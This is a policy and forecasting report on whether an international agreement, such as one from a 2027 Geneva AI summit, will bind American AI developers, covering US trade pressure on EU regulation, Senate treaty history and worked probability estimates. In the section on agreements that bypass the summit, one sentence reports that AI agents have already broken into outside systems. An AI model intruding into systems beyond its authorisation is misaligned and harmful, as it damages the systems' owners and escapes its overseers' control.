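Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* describes the Canadian retreat. The steel warning comes from a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026), and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports the State Department's statement.

A threat of trade action can come much faster than the action itself. In July, Trump said he would "immediately" open an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to AFP's *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*. Section 301 lets the administration impose tariffs after finding that a foreign practice is unfair to American business. Four months later, a campaigner's opinion piece in Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to open the investigation.

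A tariff threat can be effective even if it is never carried out, because a small tariff can cost far more than a fine. European companies sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on that trade would cost over €5 billion a year, nearly nine times the maximum fine for the developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

European officials disagree about whether the threats have worked. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* cites a Financial Times report that the threats have influenced how the Commission handles cases against American companies. One official told the newspaper that Brussels avoids unnecessary provocation over technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that pressure stops it from opening investigations. The Google fine supports Whelan, though it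 does not show whether the Commission would have acted sooner or fined more without the threats. The Commission's decision on OpenAI and Anthropic will be better evidence of whether the threats work in AI cases.

### Trade agreements that limit regulation

The United States also asks trading partners to promise restraint in advance. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Greer, the US Trade Representative, told a House committee in April 2026 that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU. His office was then conducting Section 301 investigations of all three.

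In August 2025 the United States and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", in a joint statement quoted in *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026). The statement did not define "unjustified", and the EU has kept insisting that its digital laws are not negotiable. The EU also promised, more specifically, not to adopt network usage fees, which would make companies such as Google pay European telecoms firms for carrying their traffic. South Korea agreed that November not to discriminate against American companies in its rules on online platforms. Both texts are political commitments, though a breach could bring a trade dispute.

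The USMCA, a binding trade agreement that took effect in 2020, bars Canada, Mexico and the United States from demanding a company's source code as a condition of letting it sell software. Canada could therefore breach the agreement if it made every developer hand over its training code before release. A regulator can still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection, such as an inquiry into one incident. Whether model weights count as source code is unsettled.

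Under these promises, a country can still require safety tests or incident reports as long as it treats all developers alike. The AI Act's threshold formally applies to all developers equally, but most of those above it are American. Under Section 301, the administration decides for itself whether a foreign rule is discriminatory.

### What a summit could add

European governments adopted a declaration on trustworthy, safe and sovereign AI at an AI conference in Dublin on 14 October 2026, according to Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit*. Virkkunen announced at the same conference that the AI Office had begun enforcing its rules. A law passed two years earlier required OpenAI and Anthropic to answer the Commission, and they would have had to do so even without the declaration.

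A summit would be more useful for agreeing on test methods. The Commission sent developers guidance on outside evaluations along with its questions, TVN24 reports. If governments at Geneva endorsed a common method, perhaps one from the network of AI institutes, the Commission could accept it under the AI Act and California could treat it as an international standard. The method would then gain legal force without the United States joining any agreement, and developers could run one evaluation for several regulators. A common form for incident reports would also save them work.

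Governments could go further and accept each other's test results. The EU and the United States have done this since 1998 for products such as telecoms equipment, which laboratories in one territory can certify for sale in the other. That works because both sides require the tests. Congress has not required tests for frontier models, so the United States has no equivalent to offer.

Other countries could also jointly adopt rules like the EU's. Virkkunen said on 29 September that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite American opposition, and would enforce its own law in the meantime, according to the Armenian news site Mitk.am. A week earlier, Finland and Norway had proposed an international body to oversee AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU.

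An agreement among those countries would not bind the United States. But if each of them passed a law like the AI Act, American companies would have to comply in a much larger market, and they would lose more by keeping a model out of it. The US government would also have to threaten many governments at once, including some it needs for its supply-chain agreements.

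## How to estimate the chance for a given summit

A forecast for a summit depends heavily on what counts as a binding result. Governments will almost certainly endorse some kind of declaration at the Geneva summit in June 2027, but the chance that the summit leads to an enforceable duty on American AI companies within five years is about 1% at most.

### Turning the question into one that can be settled

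A forecaster has to name the summit, set a deadline and decide what counts as binding, whether signature is enough and what counts as affecting American industry. One version for Geneva is:

*By 22 June 2032, will the United States have consented to a legally binding agreement that governments adopted at the Geneva summit, or negotiated under a mandate from it, and that requires safety measures from private AI developers? And will an American law or regulation impose those measures?*

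The question needs a deadline because a treaty can remain pending in the Senate for decades. Unlike a bill, which expires at the end of each Congress, a treaty stays before the Senate until senators dispose of it or return it to the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026).

The simplest test for "binding" is how the State Department classifies the text in its reports to Congress. Forecasters should allow about six months after the deadline for the report to appear. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon, 2026) describes a government audit of 311 agreements and instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third were reported late, and Congress learned of one almost five months after it became final.

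A signature should not count, because a later president can undo it. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers exports of conventional weapons, in September 2013. President Obama sent it to the Senate in December 2016 and said that it required no change to American law. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee took no action, and in April 2019 President Trump announced that he was withdrawing the signature, as *President Trump Unsigns Arms Trade Treaty After Requesting Its Return* recounts.

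Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* has a useful definition of an effect on industry. It covers any new requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI models, if the requirement is meant to prevent material harm. Examples include risk assessments, safety evaluations and incident reports. A treaty that only repeats existing American law should also count, because Congress could not then repeal the law without putting the country in breach.

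Questions with looser criteria resolve to yes much sooner. Good Judgment Open (2025), a forecasting site, ran a question on a US-China agreement for which a joint statement was enough. It closed on 11 June 2025, a month after the statement used as its example. A betting market listed in Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* would have resolved to yes on any formal dialogue on AI safety. The channel the two governments announced in September 2026 fits that wording but came after the market's 22 May deadline.

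### The Senate's record

The Senate approved just over 15 treaties a year between 1930 and 1999, according to Hathaway, in *The Death of Article II Treaties?*. Recent figures are far lower:

| Years | Treaties approved |
|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 7 |
| 2017–18 | 6 |
| 2019–20 | At least 5 |
| 2021–22 | 4 |
| 2023–24 | 1 |
| 2025 to August 2026 | None found |

The first two figures come from Bromund's *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump* (2019). Becker's *Senate approves tax treaties with major trading partners* lists four of the five from 2019, all tax agreements. The fifth is North Macedonia's entry into NATO. The figures for 2021 to 2024 come from two editions of the U.S. Senate's *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties*, a list with some gaps, the Senate has received one treaty since the start of 2025, on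 legal assistance with the United Arab Emirates. It arrived six days before Biden left office.

Nearly all the treaties the Senate has approved since 2019 dealt with taxes, extradition, fisheries or new NATO members. The exception, and the best comparison for AI, is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which makes countries cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners. American manufacturers supported it, and Congress had already ordered the cuts in a 2020 statute. Even so, the Senate didn't approve it until nearly six years after governments had adopted it, and the vote was 69 to 27, only five more than it needed.

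Most treaties that fail never get a vote. Senators usually approve treaties by unanimous consent, as Hathaway explains, so a single objection can force the leadership to spend days of floor time or give up. A tax treaty with Chile, signed in 2010, did not pass until June 2023, when the vote was 95 to 2, according to the U.S. Senate. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reached the Senate in 1994 and is still there. The oldest entry in the U.S. Senate's 2006 list, *Treaties*, was a labour convention that had arrived in August 1949.

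### From mandate to entry into force

If Geneva produces anything binding, it will more likely be a mandate, a formal decision to negotiate a treaty, than a finished text. Earlier mandates give some idea of the time needed:

| Agreement | Mandate | Adopted | In force | Time from mandate | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kigali Amendment | November 2015 | October 2016 | January 2019 | 3 years 2 months | Joined in 2022 |
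| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months | Joined in 1988 |
| Paris climate agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4 years 11 months | Joined in 2016; has since left twice |
| Arms Trade Treaty | December 2009 | April 2013 | December 2014 | 5 years | Signed in 2013; renounced in 2019 |
| Minamata Convention on Mercury | February 2009 | October 2013 | August 2017 | 8 years 6 months | Joined in 2013 |
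| Nuclear test-ban treaty | August 1993 | September 1996 | Not in force | 33 years so far | Signed in 1996; Senate rejected it in 1999 |

The median for the five that took effect is 4 years 11 months. At that pace, a treaty mandated in Geneva would take effect in May 2032, a month before the deadline. The Council of Europe's AI convention has been no quicker and is still not in force.

The table also makes treaty negotiations look more successful than they are, because all six it lists produced a treaty. It leaves out, for example, the talks on inspections for germ weapons, which began in 1995 and never produced one.

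### Public forecasts

Few people have published forecasts on AI treaties. The closest are two questions in *Forecasting AI Futures* on Metaculus, a site that scores users on the accuracy of their probabilities. Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021) concerns a ban on autonomous weapons. Manifold's *AI Singularity Props*, where users bet play money, includes a bet on a US-China agreement.

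| Question | Chance | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Fit with the Geneva question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China are both party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 16% by 2030; 25% by 2035 | 22 | October 2025 | Fair: tests consent, but any forum counts and companies need not have duties |
| US and China have both signed such a treaty | 26% by 2030; 40% by 2035; 50% by 2040 | 26 | October 2025 | Weaker: signature is enough |
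| US signs a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 | 5% | 48 | Not shown | Poor: military systems only |
| US and China sign an agreement restricting frontier research before 2027 | 6% | Not shown | March 2026 | Poor: deadline falls before Geneva |

Dividing 16% by 26% gives roughly a 62% chance that a treaty both countries sign by 2030 would also bind them by then. That looks too high, given how long the United States takes to ratify treaties it has signed. The two groups of forecasters were small and not identical, so the ratio is only weak evidence.

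Forecasters have also become more doubtful. In January 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that a treaty would be signed by 2030. Both October 2025 forecasts predate the US-China incident channel, which might have raised them a little. None of the four questions mentions a summit, so they are more useful for checking the total chance across all forums than for estimating what the Geneva summit will produce.

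### A worked estimate for Geneva

The Geneva question breaks into five steps. Each probability below assumes that all the steps above it have already happened. The numbers are judgements, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

| Step | Low | High | Reason for the low value | Reason for the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments at Geneva adopt a binding text or a mandate to negotiate one | 2% | 10% | No summit has done so, and a treaty is not among the Swiss aims | Guterres wants a global framework by November 2027, and 22 countries and the EU back an oversight body |
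| The United States signs the result | 20% | 50% | Trump opposes global rules and is in office until January 2029 | Talks would probably end under his successor, and presidents often sign treaties they cannot ratify |
| The agreement makes countries regulate private developers | 30% | 60% | American negotiators have resisted this before, and a soft text is easier to sign | A safety agreement that left out the developers would have little purpose |
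| The United States consents by June 2032 | 15% | 40% | The Kigali Amendment took six years and the Chilean tax treaty 13 | With a domestic AI law in place, a president might not need the Senate |
| An American law or regulation imposes the duty | 60% | 90% | Congress passed the chemical weapons statute 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty | The United States often waits until it has the law before it joins |

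Multiplying the columns gives:

- **Low:** 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.000108, or about 0.01%.
- **High:** 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.0108, or about 1.1%.

Multiplying values near the middle of each range (5%, 35%, 45%, 25% and 75%) gives a single estimate of about 0.15%, or one chance in 700.

The 10% for a text or mandate is generous. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the four summits so far. That gives one in six, or 17%. But the rule leaves out everything else known about the event, and hosts who want a treaty mandate usually start seeking support long before the meeting.

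Even if governments adopted a mandate in Geneva, the other four steps would leave only a 0.5% to 11% chance that American companies would have a new duty by 2032. So even if headlines called the decision to negotiate "historic," it probably wouldn't lead to binding obligations for those companies by then.

The same summit gives very different answers under different wordings:

| What counts as a yes | Chance |
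|---|---|
| Governments endorse a declaration | About 95% |
| The United States endorses it | 50% to 75% |
| Governments adopt a binding text or a mandate | 2% to 10% |
| The United States signs the resulting agreement by June 2032 | 0.4% to 5% |
| American companies have a duty under it by June 2032 | 0.01% to 1% |
| American companies have a duty under it when the summit closes | Close to zero |

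The range for an American endorsement reflects three endorsements in four summits, but only one in two under Trump.

### Agreements that bypass the summit

A serious incident could achieve more than a summit. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a convention that requires countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents. It took effect that October, and the United States ratified it in 1988. American nuclear plants already had to report accidents to their regulator, so the government could promise to share information it already collected.

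Trump has also made a quick deal in a crisis. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 17 June he signed a memorandum with Iran's president (Alacaci, 2026, *US Senate adopts War Powers Resolution directing end to Iran hostilities*). But Nixon considers that memorandum at least arguably non-binding, and a sudden AI agreement with China could easily be non-binding too.

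*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that Trump and Xi negotiate a treaty through their trade talks, without waiting for an incident. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives reasons for doubt. At the first official AI talks in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie also argues that Washington should refuse any deal that trades chips for safety promises, probably the kind Beijing would like best.

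The path through an incident has three steps, again conditional and again judgements:

- Both governments treat an AI incident as a crisis by June 2032: 30% to 60%. AI agents have already broken into outside systems, though nobody has yet treated this as a crisis between the two countries.
- They respond with a binding agreement that covers private developers: 3% to 15%. A hotline or joint statement would be quicker.
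- The United States consents and has the necessary law by the deadline: 30% to 60%. A crisis would make senators more willing to act.

Together these give a chance of 0.3% to 5.4%. Agreements could also come without a crisis, for instance from the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates or from a new president who ratifies the Council of Europe convention and applies it to companies. A reasonable range for all the routes without a crisis is 0.5% to 4%.

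Adding the probabilities of the three paths gives a roughly 1% to 10% chance that some new international agreement imposes duties on American developers by June 2032. This sum is slightly too high because more than one path could succeed. Geneva contributes at most about a tenth of the sum.

### Signs to watch before June 2027

| Sign | What should change |
|---|---|
| A draft contains "the Parties shall", a clause on consent or a decision to open negotiations | Raise the chance of a text or mandate above 50% |
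| Switzerland convenes government negotiators, not only panels and workshops | Raise it to perhaps 15% |
| No government has proposed treaty language by the end of April | Lower it to 1% or less |
| Congress passes a law on incident reports or testing | Roughly double the chance of American consent, and raise the chance of an implementing law |
| Washington imposes tariffs over the EU's AI cases | Lower the chance of an American signature |
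| The United States stays away from Geneva | Lower the chance of a signature, but raise the chance of a mandate slightly, since the others need not soften it |
| The United States and China exchange signed notes that define an "incident" | Raise the estimate for a bilateral agreement, not for Geneva |
| An AI incident does serious damage in several countries | Raise every estimate, and the bilateral one most |

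The draft of the summit's final text is the strongest evidence, but it may appear less than two weeks before the final version, as in Paris and New Delhi. A longer list of endorsers, a new voluntary pledge or praise from chief executives should hardly change the estimate, since earlier summits had all of these without producing a treaty.

### Errors to avoid

The most common mistake is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Congress passes an AI reporting law. The chance that the United States joins a matching treaty is 50% with the law and 5% without it. The chance of getting both the law and the treaty is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. A forecaster who ignored the link would multiply 30% by the overall chance of joining, 18.5%, and get 5.6%, little more than a third of the right answer.

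Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. A strict duty on companies makes an agreement more useful but an American signature less likely, so a forecaster can't use the chance of the United States signing a weak text as the chance of it signing a strong one.

It is easy to be too pessimistic when multiplying a long chain of probabilities. Lowering each of five probabilities by a third reduces their product to less than a seventh of its original value. The low figure for Geneva assumes the worst at every step, so it is better read as a floor than as a likely value.

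Past approval rates can also mislead. Obama sent the Senate 38 treaties, and it approved 15 of them (39%) while he was in office, by Hathaway's count. That rate is not the chance that the United States will join a treaty it has signed, because presidents hold back many treaties they expect to fail, and the Senate approved a few of Obama's after he left office.
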